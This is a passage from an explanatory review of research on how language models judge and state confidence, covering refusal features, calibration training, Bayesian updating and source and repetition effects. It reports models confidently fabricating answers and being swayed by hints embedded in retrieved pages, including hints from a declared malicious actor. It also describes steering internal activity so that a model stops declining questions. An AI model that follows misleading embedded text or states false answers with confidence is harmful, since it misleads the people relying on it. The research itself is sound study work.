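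Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how a familiar name can lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to give a false answer. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. The model therefore declines to answer a question about the invented Michael Batkin but answers one about Michael Jordan. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. Anthropic's researchers suggest that Karpathy's name suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall a suitable paper.

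A model that recognises an athlete's name usually knows the athlete's sport, so recognition is a reasonable shortcut for judging whether it can answer. But the model also recognises the name when asked about the athlete's first teacher, whom the training text may never have mentioned. This could help explain why models in the study by Ni and colleagues were slightly more confident in wrong birthplaces when the player was more famous. However, that study did not examine internal features, and the two studies of features measured whether models answered, not their stated confidence.

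### Errors that resemble correct recall

Once a model starts to answer, its internal activity might still show that the answer is wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that this depends on which of two kinds of error the model makes. Unassociated errors have no basis in what the model learned, like a random date given as a stranger's birthday. Associated errors follow a misleading connection from training, as when a model gives a film's producer as its director.

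When the model made associated errors, its internal activity largely overlapped with its activity during correct answers, and standard detection methods failed on these errors. The activity mainly reflected whether the model was recalling something it had learned, true or not. Such a detector could therefore flag the invented birthday but miss the popular mistake.

Slocum and colleagues trained probes that caught most implanted falsehoods but missed those about events after the model's original training, which no earlier text contradicted. Such probes may detect a conflict between two things the model has learned. If so, they would not help with a misconception that the training text rarely contradicts.

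### From the answer to a number

A model could work out its confidence only when someone asks for it, or it could form a judgment earlier and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* by adding patterns of activity associated with high or low confidence at different points in the text. Adding them just after the answer clearly raised or lowered the rating the model gave later, but adding them at the first token of the answer had no effect. This supports the second account, in which the model stores a judgment once it has finished answering. They also found that the stated number was not simply a report of the token probabilities.

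*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compares stated confidence with answer probability on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, using four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, and larger models from DeepSeek and Qwen). The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But when the models could decline to answer, each measure helped predict whether they did, even after accounting for the other.

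Stated confidence and answer probability seem to draw on the same internal activity. In Gemma, linear probes at the position just before the answer, with the options already in the prompt, explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% in answer probability. But this activity contained little information about whether the answer was right. A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of 0.59, and Gemma's answer probability did about as well, at 0.62.

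Pushing this activity from low to high confidence cut the share of questions Gemma declined from 66.5% to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, so Gemma became much more willing to answer without gaining any knowledge.

The study also scored how closely each question matched text that a search could retrieve. For GPT-4o, answer probability affected whether the model declined to answer roughly ten times as much as this score did. This suggests that the availability of relevant text had little effect of its own. However, the score is a poor measure of evidential support, since text can match a question without supporting any particular answer.

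### The components that raise the number

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. On questions taken from Google searches, Qwen was correct about a fifth of the time, but its average confidence rating was 76.

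To measure the pull towards high numbers before the model writes one, the researchers compared its logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c\in H}z_c-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c\in L}z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit for the first token of the number $c$, $H$ contains six numbers from 70 to 99, and $L$ contains six from 0 to 30. A larger gap means a stronger tendency towards high confidence.

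Zhao and colleagues then took conversations where the model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the correct one, and measured the gap again. Confidence rose in some cases and fell in others. They selected the cases where it fell sharply, because these seemed to show overconfidence most clearly, and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the fall.

A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, produced most of the effect. In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections were enough to reproduce most of it. Removing those connections eliminated 75% to 79% of the gap. Eight of the ten most important components were the same for obscure facts, search questions and exam questions.

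The researchers searched the same Qwen conversations for the components that retrieve the answer. Only three of the top ten for retrieval were also in the top ten for stated confidence. Earlier work by Teplica and colleagues had traced a model's actual uncertainty to largely the same parts that handle facts. If the stated number reflected that uncertainty, its components should overlap more with the retrieval components. This comparison covers one small model and one set of questions, all of which the model had answered wrongly.

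### Confidence in the model's own answer

Another test replaced Qwen's wrong answers with four kinds of alternative. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model had said "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
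| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

A fall of 8.5 makes a typical high number about 5,000 times less likely relative to a typical low one. An absurd occupation lowered confidence about as much as the true one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond much more to whether the model gave the answer than to whether the answer is correct.

That conclusion applies to cases they chose because the correct answer had lowered confidence. Where the correct answer raised confidence, they found a different set of components, with no overlap in the top ten. The models may therefore have some way of responding to a correct answer that this selection left out. A model also usually assigns a high probability to its own answer, so some of its preference for that answer could come from the probability.

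Weakening the overconfidence components brought the average rating closer to accuracy. For Qwen on the search questions, ECE fell from 0.551 to 0.103. But lowering every rating by a similar amount would also reduce ECE. The Brier score helps check for this. It averages the squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The adjusted model scored 0.159, about the same as the 0.16 or so it would get by always reporting its overall accuracy of about 21%.

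On the exam questions, the best adjusted Qwen model scored 0.263, while giving every answer a confidence of 62.5%, the overall accuracy, would score 0.234. The intervention therefore corrected the general level of confidence but did little or nothing to make confidence a better guide to which answers were right. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen had similar components and a similar fall in ECE.

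### Tracing the number to training examples

A model also learns from examples how people talk about confidence, including pages on statistics and conversations in which someone claims to be "100% sure". Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, compared the influence of such text with that of text about the subject of the question. Their method, TracVC, has four steps:

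1. The model answers a question and then gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that its answer is correct.
2. A search engine finds the ten training examples whose words best match the question and answer. These are the content examples.
3. The search engine also finds the ten examples that best match the request for confidence and the number given. These are the confidence examples.
4. The researchers estimate the influence of all 20 examples and compare the two groups.

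The influence of a training example $d$ is the cosine similarity of two gradients:

$$\psi(d)=\frac{\nabla\ell(w,d)\cdot\nabla\ell(w,(q,a,p,c))}{\|\nabla\ell(w,d)\|\,\|\nabla\ell(w,(q,a,p,c))\|}$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss and $w$ is the set of numbers the model uses to represent its input tokens. The question is $q$, the answer is $a$, the request for confidence is $p$ and the stated number is $c$. Each gradient is the direction of change in $w$ that would most increase the loss on a text. A similarity of 1 means training on the example would change $w$ in the same direction as training on the conversation. A similarity of 0 means the two directions are unrelated, and a negative similarity means they are opposed.

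For each question, the researchers compare each content example with each confidence example, making 100 pairs. They then calculate a content-over-confidence ratio across all questions:

$$\mathrm{ccr}=\frac{\text{pairs in which the content example has more influence}}{\text{pairs in which the confidence example has more influence}}$$

A ratio above 1 means content examples win more often. Xia and colleagues applied this measure to 4,817 questions from five sets, using three OLMo chat models.

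| Model | Ratio | Pairs won by content | Higher average influence | Most influential example, most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 13B | 0.78 | 44% | Content | Confidence |
| OLMo2 7B | 1.42 | 59% | Content | Content |
| OLMo 7B | 1.16 | 54% | Largely overlapping | Confidence |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2 13B may imitate the way people express certainty without learning when it is justified. They also suggest that larger models may pick up superficial patterns more easily, but their comparison includes only one larger model. Which kind of example matters more also depends on the summary statistic. In OLMo2 13B, confidence examples more often have the greater influence within a pair, but content examples have more influence on average. In OLMo 7B, content examples more often have the greater influence within a pair, but the single most influential example usually concerns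 confidence.

Some of the scores are also very small. When OLMo2 13B named one of the people who escaped from Alcatraz and gave a confidence of 0.8, the most influential pretraining example was documentation for speech-recognition software that mentioned a confidence between 0.0 and 1.0. Its influence score was only 0.011. The ratio gives a small difference in score between two nearly irrelevant examples the same weight as a large difference.

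### What TracVC can measure

The search in TracVC matches words, so it can miss relevant documents that use different wording and return irrelevant ones that share a few terms. Ten examples per group are also a tiny sample of the training text. Xia and colleagues acknowledge both limits and note that a single example can affect the model through its content and through the way it expresses confidence. They compared gradients because this takes little enough computation to be practical for large models. They did not check the results against other estimates of influence or by retraining without the examples.

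Another problem is that the formula uses the loss on the whole conversation, and the stated number is only a small part of that text. When the researchers left the number out, the ratios barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2 13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2 7B. They take this as evidence that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the ratio is weak evidence of why the model gave one number instead of another.

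Even a perfect measure of how much content influences confidence would not separate familiarity from support. OLMo 7B said, with a confidence of 1.0, that "Frank Morris & the Three Stooges" escaped from Alcatraz. Its most influential example was a relevant page naming Frank Lee Morris and the Anglin brothers, so the content that raised its confidence did not support its answer. For both 7B models, the ratio was also highest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Pages that repeat a misconception match the question just as well as pages that correct it. Across the question sets, the ratio did not correlate with accuracy to a statistically significant degree in any of the three models.

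### Why studies disagree about stated confidence

Two studies, whose experiments differ in almost every respect, reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) report an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, which is worse than guessing, and say that models are most confident when they make things up. Meyer and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for another.

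| | Mason and Anand | Meyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200, half of them unanswerable | 99 trivia questions with known answers |
| Models | OLMo-3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B | DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Request for confidence | A question about confidence in the answer | A number given together with the answer |
| AUROC | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.956 and 0.937 |

The unanswerable questions probably account for much of the gap. They ask about the future or about invented people, papers and events, so the right response is to decline. Depending on the scoring, a sensible response can lower the AUROC. If declining counts as correct, a model lowers it by saying, with low confidence, that it doesn't know what an invented researcher discovered. If the scoring instead compares answerable questions with unanswerable ones, as Mason and Anand do for their other measures,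 a model lowers it by replying, with high confidence, that no such researcher exists. Mason and Anand do not describe the scale for stated confidence or give results for each model, so it is hard to tell how much of the reversal comes from models confidently making up answers.

The choice of model also matters. Mason and Anand tested four small open models, while Meyer and colleagues tested two commercial ones that got more than 90% of the questions right. The quality of confidence can vary greatly between models, even on questions from the same set. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Gemma 3 27B. No study has given all six models the same test of stated confidence.

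The wording of the request seems to matter less. Meyer and colleagues tried three equivalent wordings. Claude Sonnet 5's AUROC ranged from 0.909 to 0.959 across them, and one alternative wording raised DeepSeek's from 0.920 to 0.944. Asking for the confidence number after the answer instead of with it changed the AUROC by less than 0.04 in either model. These differences are much too small to explain a gap of about 0.6, although small models might be more sensitive to wording.

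The high scores are also uncertain because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight. With nine errors, a single wrong answer can change the AUROC by up to 0.11. Meyer and colleagues had to correct the scoring by hand. It had marked seven right answers as wrong, including one that gave "Hazell" instead of "James Hazell", and such mistakes make a confident right answer look like overconfidence.

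In a small test on biographies, DeepSeek's average confidence was 0.919 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.830 for those it contradicted. The AUROC was 0.884, but Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, and DeepSeek's confidence in one of them was at least 0.90.

A third study suggests that small models' ratings may be uninformative on ordinary questions rather than reversed. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. Every question had a correct answer, and the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.04. This supports the view that the unanswerable questions caused the reversal, but predicting accuracy before answering is a different task from rating a finished answer.

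Mason and Anand also found that the models' token probabilities were more useful than their stated confidence. The entropy of these probabilities, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible, separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.757. But the pattern reversed for citations, where invented references had lower entropy than real ones. Mason and Anand attribute this to how easily a model can produce a familiar format, such as a surname followed by a year, even when no such work exists.

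### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax and colleagues then trained small additions to each model, including a probe that reads its final internal activity, to better predict the model's accuracy on a question from the question and its options. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gave to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and each had four or ten options.

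The correlation with accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics left out of the training, but the first figure uses numbers that the models wrote and the second uses the probe's output. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from using the probe instead of the written numbers.

The researchers also wanted to know what the trained predictions were following. They compared them with sample agreement, which they calculated from the probabilities of the options instead of drawing repeated answers:

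$$\text{agreement}=1-\frac{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}{\ln M}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$ and $M$ is the number of options. Agreement is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its agreement is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 97% if the 97% option is correct and 1% if another option is.

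On medical topics that were not in its training, Qwen3.5-9B's predicted accuracy correlated at 0.94 with agreement and at 0.81 with actual accuracy. Its predictions were least accurate on questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option. Its accuracy on these questions was near zero, but many of its predictions were high. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although it did worse than that on many questions.

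In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with agreement (0.84). The arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions, because their difficulty fell between that of question types the model had trained on. The medical and science tests covered separate subjects, such as ophthalmology or philosophy.

To check whether similarity to the training questions explained this, the researchers tested every trained model on every set. Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but agreement on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine followed agreement everywhere. Across about 38,600 test questions, predictions moved closer to agreement and further from accuracy as the questions became less similar to the training questions (a correlation of 0.49).

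Yax and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of learning. A model can learn how well it does on particular topics, but this doesn't carry over to new topics. It can also learn to detect how strongly it favours one answer, which works for any question. The second ability appeared earlier in training and remained when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, whereas the ability to follow accuracy mostly disappeared.

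Yax and colleagues argue that false beliefs learned from training text may be impossible to detect from inside the model, because the model can favour them as strongly as true ones. Training on a broad set of questions might therefore lower the model's confidence in guesses but barely change its confidence in consistent errors. Yax and colleagues did not measure how often the answers appeared in training text, so their results link confidence to the strength of the model's preference, not directly to familiarity.

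### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train the stated number itself, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that earned a high reward. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model reason through factual questions, answer, and state a confidence $p$. The reward was $2p-p^2$ for a correct answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, the expected reward is

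$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2=2qp-p^2$$

which is highest when $p=q$. With a 60% chance of being right, for example, a model earns 0.36 on average by reporting 0.6 and only 0.27 by reporting 0.9.

Training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy changed little, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors with a stated confidence above 0.7, which the researchers classed as strongly overconfident, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Always reporting 35.8% confidence would give a Brier score of about 0.23, so the training did more than lower the model's confidence overall. It also made the model better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, which the adjustments by Zhao and colleagues hardly did.

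Guo and colleagues conclude from the model's internal activity that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had. The training reward, like the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, depends only on whether the answer matches the key, so a model can earn it by relying on familiarity instead of evidence.

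## How confidence responds to evidence in the prompt

When a prompt contains evidence for or against an answer, a model's confidence in that answer should change. Experimenters who write the evidence know what it supports, so they can measure how closely the model's confidence tracks that evidence.

### Four Bayesian assumptions

Bayesian epistemology treats degrees of belief as probabilities. Kim and colleagues take four assumptions from it, in which $H$ is a claim, $E$ is a piece of evidence and $\theta$ is everything already known:

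- Confirmation: evidence supports a claim exactly when it makes the claim more probable, so $P(H\mid E,\theta)>P(H\mid\theta)$.
- Disconfirmation: evidence counts against a claim exactly when it makes the claim less probable, so $P(H\mid E,\theta)<P(H\mid\theta)$.
- Irrelevance: evidence has no bearing on a claim exactly when it leaves the probability unchanged, so $P(H\mid E,\theta)=P(H\mid\theta)$.
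- Evidence strength: one piece of evidence, $E_1$, is better support than another, $E_2$, exactly when it makes the claim more probable than the other does, so $P(H\mid E_1,\theta)>P(H\mid E_2,\theta)$.

Suppose the claim is that a bridge opened in 1932. An engineering record that gives that date should raise a reader's confidence, a record that gives 1935 should lower it, and a soup recipe should leave it unchanged. The engineering record should raise confidence more than an anonymous post with the same date. The assumptions give only the direction of each change, and Bayes' rule gives its size.

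### Supporting, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on science questions, trivia and school arithmetic. Each question came with a text supporting the correct answer, which for arithmetic is a worked solution. They altered these texts in five ways:

- Conflicting evidence replaces every sentence with one that conflicts with it.
- Incomplete evidence leaves out about half of the sentences.
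- Contradictory evidence keeps the whole text and adds conflicting versions of half its sentences.
- Irrelevant evidence is the text for a different question from the same set.
- Coincidental evidence reaches the correct answer for a bad reason, such as a guess, a vague memory or faulty working.

The last column of this table gives a range because stated confidence, answer probability and sample agreement were measured in separate runs. The figures are for GPT-3.5 on arithmetic.

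| Evidence in the prompt | Stated confidence | Answer probability | Sample agreement | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 21.8% | 42.2% | 8–12% |
| Original | 99.8% | 93.2% | 98.6% | 95–97% |
| Conflicting | 93.1% | 73.8% | 83.8% | 2–3% |
| Incomplete | 96.0% | 76.5% | 86.0% | 67–72% |
| Contradictory | 94.9% | 80.1% | 84.8% | 76–78% |
| Irrelevant | 76.5% | 17.2% | 37.7% | 6–7% |
| Coincidental | 98.8% | 93.3% | 97.7% | 84–85% |

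The original texts raised all three measures for both models on every set of questions, as the confirmation assumption requires. With conflicting evidence, GPT-3.5 was 93% confident in its arithmetic answers, but only 2% of them were correct.

That result may show the model using evidence, even though it looks like a complete failure to do so. The assumptions concern one fixed claim, whereas the experiment measured the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. If GPT-3.5 copied the result of a wrong solution, its confidence followed the false evidence it had. It probably couldn't have rejected the solution from its own knowledge, since it answered only about a tenth of these questions correctly without help. A stricter test of disconfirmation would measure the model's confidence in its original answer before and after it saw the conflicting text.

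In the other five combinations of model and question set, conflicting evidence lowered stated confidence by 2 to 5 percentage points. GPT-3.5's confidence on arithmetic rose by 19 points, which offset these falls and left the average almost unchanged (p = 0.99). Kim and colleagues conclude that only GPT-4o's stated confidence fell consistently enough to fit the disconfirmation assumption.

Irrelevant evidence lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence on science questions from 85% to 71%, though it should have had no effect. Accuracy also fell by 14 percentage points, from 67% to 53%. The text had distracted the model, and its lower confidence reflected that. Text from a different field, such as arithmetic for a science question, was less distracting.

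Contradictory evidence had nearly the same effect as the original text. Even when every true sentence had a conflicting counterpart, GPT-4o answered 92% of the science questions correctly and stated 96% confidence. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards correct information. GPT-4o could answer 73% of these questions without any text, so it may have used information from its training to choose between the two versions. The true sentences also came first, which may have helped.

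### Reliability affects the stated number more than the answer probability

Coincidental evidence raised GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions from 73% to 88% and its answer probability from 62% to 83%, but its stated confidence fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.2%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on trivia rose from 85% to 97%, while its stated confidence stayed at about 82%, although the original texts had raised it to 92%. These figures suggest that stated confidence partly reflected the poor reasoning in the evidence, even though the models used the answers it led to. Kim and colleagues, however, conclude that models handle unreliable evidence badly.

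A second experiment varied only the strength of the evidence. Every text gave the correct answer to a science question, but the stronger version came from a reputable source, contained more detail, was more recent or described a controlled experiment. The stronger versions raised stated confidence (p = 0.015) and sample agreement (p = 0.038), but not answer probability (p = 0.758).

In Kim and colleagues' separate test of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the source of an answer affected the model's stated confidence much more than its answer probability. Stated confidence was 98% when the answer came from an authoritative source and 82% when it came from an anonymous or individual one, while answer probability was 94% and 96%, respectively. A possible explanation is that answer probability mainly reflects which words the model will write next, and the model will probably repeat an answer in the prompt whoever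 wrote it.

Gemini's stated confidence was slightly higher with detailed evidence than with general evidence (98% against 94%), but its accuracy was lower (80% against 87%). Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra detail made the answer harder to find.

### Newer tests of Bayesian updating

All three of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Later work has not repeated the experiment, but *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) examined a related ability in newer models. It first tested whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. If a model assigns 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, someone could sell it bets on both for a total of 1.10, and exactly one bet would pay out 1. The model would be certain to lose 0.10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

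They also built an environment called ProteinWorld, in which a model has to identify an invented type of protein from a series of experiments. Software generates new names and probabilities for each game, so the model can't rely on familiarity from training. The model is given a starting probability for each type and updates these probabilities after each result. The researchers then compare its probabilities with those from Bayes' rule.

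Without step-by-step reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers that no formula gives directly. Models can therefore follow Bayes' rule when a problem specifies the relevant probabilities. A news report or web page rarely states how likely it is to be wrong, so a model has to estimate that before calculating.

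Other work suggests that the confidence a model states is a poor measure of how it updates its beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that early in a game, beliefs read from a model's internal activity change more in line with Bayes' rule than the beliefs it states. Updating gets worse as the game goes on. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that models asked directly for a single probability tend to give values close to 0 or 100%. Confidence that starts near 100% has little room to rise. GPT-4o, for example, stated more than 90% on all three of Kim and colleagues' question sets before it saw any evidence.

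### Hints of stated reliability

An experimenter can state a source's reliability in the prompt instead of having to estimate it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) did this with four-option exam questions. The prompt described an independent predictor that is correct with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, then gave the predictor's choice.

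If that option is right, the predictor names it with probability $r$. If another option is right, the predictor names it with probability $(1-r)/3$. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the named option by the ratio of these two probabilities, so its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, should change by

$$\Delta_{\text{Bayes}}(r)=\ln\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At $r=25\%$ the predictor does no better than chance and the change is zero. Below 25%, the hint is evidence against the option it names.

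The researchers tested two small reasoning models, Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, on 200 questions each. They had the models answer each question at least 200 times with and without the hint, and counted how often the models chose the named option.

| Stated accuracy | Change under Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
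| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

Both models moved towards the option named in the hint at every stated level of accuracy, even when the prompt described the predictor as always wrong. Without a hint, they chose that option about 49% of the time. With a hint from a predictor no better than chance, Gemma chose it 72% of the time and Qwen 85%. Qwen's shift matched Bayes' rule when the stated accuracy was 95%, but this was partly because Qwen moved a long way towards any hint. Under Bayes' rule, the shift in log-odds should have grown by 5.89 as the stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, but it grew by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

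In another test, the hint was that a professor thinks a particular option is not the answer, and both models moved away from that option (by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma). This counts against the explanation that a model moves towards an option merely because the prompt names it again. The models could use a direct denial, but they did not work out that an option is less likely to be right when a very inaccurate predictor chooses it.

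The size of the shift depended on who gave the hint. A professor's opinion moved Qwen by 3.86, and the opinion of the user's dog moved it by 2.40. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" moved both models slightly towards the named option, by about 0.44. The researchers also placed hints inside what looked like a retrieved web page. Warning the model not to trust the page reduced the shift by 1.0 to 2.0, but a shift of 1.0 to 2.1 remained. The warning worked better than similar warnings had during training.

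Guo and colleagues suggest that models may learn this behaviour from training that rewards them for following hints. They trained a small model on artificial questions and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and a worthless one. The model then moved strongly towards the worthless source's answers. This does not show that Qwen and Gemma learned the behaviour in the same way. Both are also very small, and the researchers did not repeat the test on larger models.

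Larger models respond to a source's reliability when they can see its record. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a log of river forecasts by two invented villagers. One villager had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models gave a new forecast more credence when it came from the more accurate villager, with increases of 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100.

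If high and low water are equally likely, taking the two records at face value gives 90% and 50%, a difference of 40 points. The differences for Qwen3.5-27B (41.1 points) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (37.8) were close to this, while the records had much less effect on GPT-5 (19.3) and Llama 3.3 70B (15.5). GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning, and when it was asked to recall how often the better forecaster had been right, its average answer was 14.25 out of 20. It may therefore have miscounted the record instead of ignoring it.

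The models gave the records more weight for some claims than for others. When the villagers gave opinions on hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever, five models still favoured the better forecaster by 18 to 30 points. For spiritual causes, the difference was at most 6 points. Giving the records less weight there isn't necessarily an error, because skill at forecasting a river may be poor evidence of knowledge about spirits. But it is no better as evidence of knowledge about fevers, for which the models relied on the records much more.

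### Source preferences

When a prompt doesn't state a source's accuracy or track record, a model can judge the source only by its name and type. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured how 13 open models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, use this information. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, place or other entity. The tables differed in only one detail, such as the person's nationality. The researchers chose alternatives that were about equally plausible, so the models' prior knowledge gave them little reason to prefer either one.

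The sources were also invented. They included newspapers and government agencies in fictional towns, people with common names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers first gave a model both tables without sources and recorded the probabilities of answers A and B, scaled so that they add up to one. They then attributed each table to a source and measured the change:

$$\text{source preference}=P(A\mid\text{tables with sources})-P(A\mid\text{tables without sources})$$

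If the probability of A rises from 50% to 65% when A comes from a newspaper and B from a private individual, the model's preference for the newspaper is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever table comes first or last.

Overall, the models favoured government sources most, followed by newspapers and then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a table with any source to a table without one, and favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The models had no record of whether a particular source had been right, so these preferences concern only the type of source and its popularity.

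When two tables are equally plausible, their sources are the only basis for choosing between them. Most models still chose one of the tables in most cases when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". Naming the sources made little difference to how often the models chose that option.

### Repetition without corroboration

Schuster and colleagues then paired a government table with a conflicting claim from social media, the kind of source the models favoured least, and strengthened the social media side in three ways. They measured how far each change shifted preference on average across all 13 models.

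| Social media side | Separate sources | Copies of the table | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |
| Two users named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |

Each new source normally adds another copy of the claim, so one can't tell whether a model is responding to the source or to the repeated text. The second and third rows separate the two. A second copy from the same user provides no new evidence, so a model that counted sources would ignore it, but it would respond to a second user whether or not the prompt repeated the table. Instead, repeating the table shifted the models' preferences almost five times as much as naming another user did, and was enough to make all 13 models favour social media over the government source.

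The test may understate how much models respond to corroboration. A second name in a heading is easy to overlook, and two anonymous users may have copied the same post, so it isn't clear how large the shift should be. But a table should not count for more when the same user repeats it. In the study by Metales and colleagues, identical reprints from different outlets greatly increased how often Llama 3.2 accepted a false claim. In this test, the effect was nearly as large when the prompt openly attributed both copies to the same source as when it attributed them to different sources.

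Telling the models to assess the credibility of each source and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original order of preference.

They had more success with training. They made a copy of Gemma 3 4B and trained it to give the same answers to a prompt with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition. The training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=0.2\,D\bigl(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\bigr)+0.8\,D\bigl(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\bigr)$$

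Here $f_t$ is the original model, $f_s$ is the copy in training, $U$ is a prompt without repetition, and $R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second removes the effect of repetition.

The training used newspapers and individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. When also instructed to consider credibility, the trained model was much less sensitive to repetition. In conflicts between a government table and one without a source, the shift due to repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points, and the preference for government fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. In conflicts between government and social media, the shift fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, while the preference for government rose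 from 3.4 to 9.1.

This training teaches a model to discount repeated text, but not to work out whether two sources are independent. The trained model also distinguished less between two users with separate tables and two users named above one table. That is an improvement if the extra table adds nothing. But in ordinary documents, two similar accounts may come from separate investigations, and a model that treated them as repetition would discount real evidence. The experiments also used forced choices without step-by-step reasoning and tables much more uniform than real search results.

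Shao and colleagues measured the error that results from discounting dependent reports too much. In their test, two sources each gave three reports about a yes-or-no question. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. The researchers compared models' answers with the exact Bayesian probability, and then told the models to count only the earliest report from each source.

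When the reports were actually independent, this instruction raised the average squared error of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.044. Both models followed it almost perfectly, and following it perfectly produces an error of 0.044 in this case. Their answers without the instruction must therefore have been almost exactly right. But counting every report is correct when reports are independent, so this result can't show whether the two models discount copies.

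Claude Haiku 5.5 did not discount copied reports enough, even though the prompt contained the information it needed to recognise them. When each source's reports were exact copies, the instruction reduced the model's average squared error by 0.030, so its root-mean-square error without the instruction was at least 17 percentage points. When the reports were independent, the same instruction increased its average squared error by nearly as much.

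### The illusory truth effect in people and models

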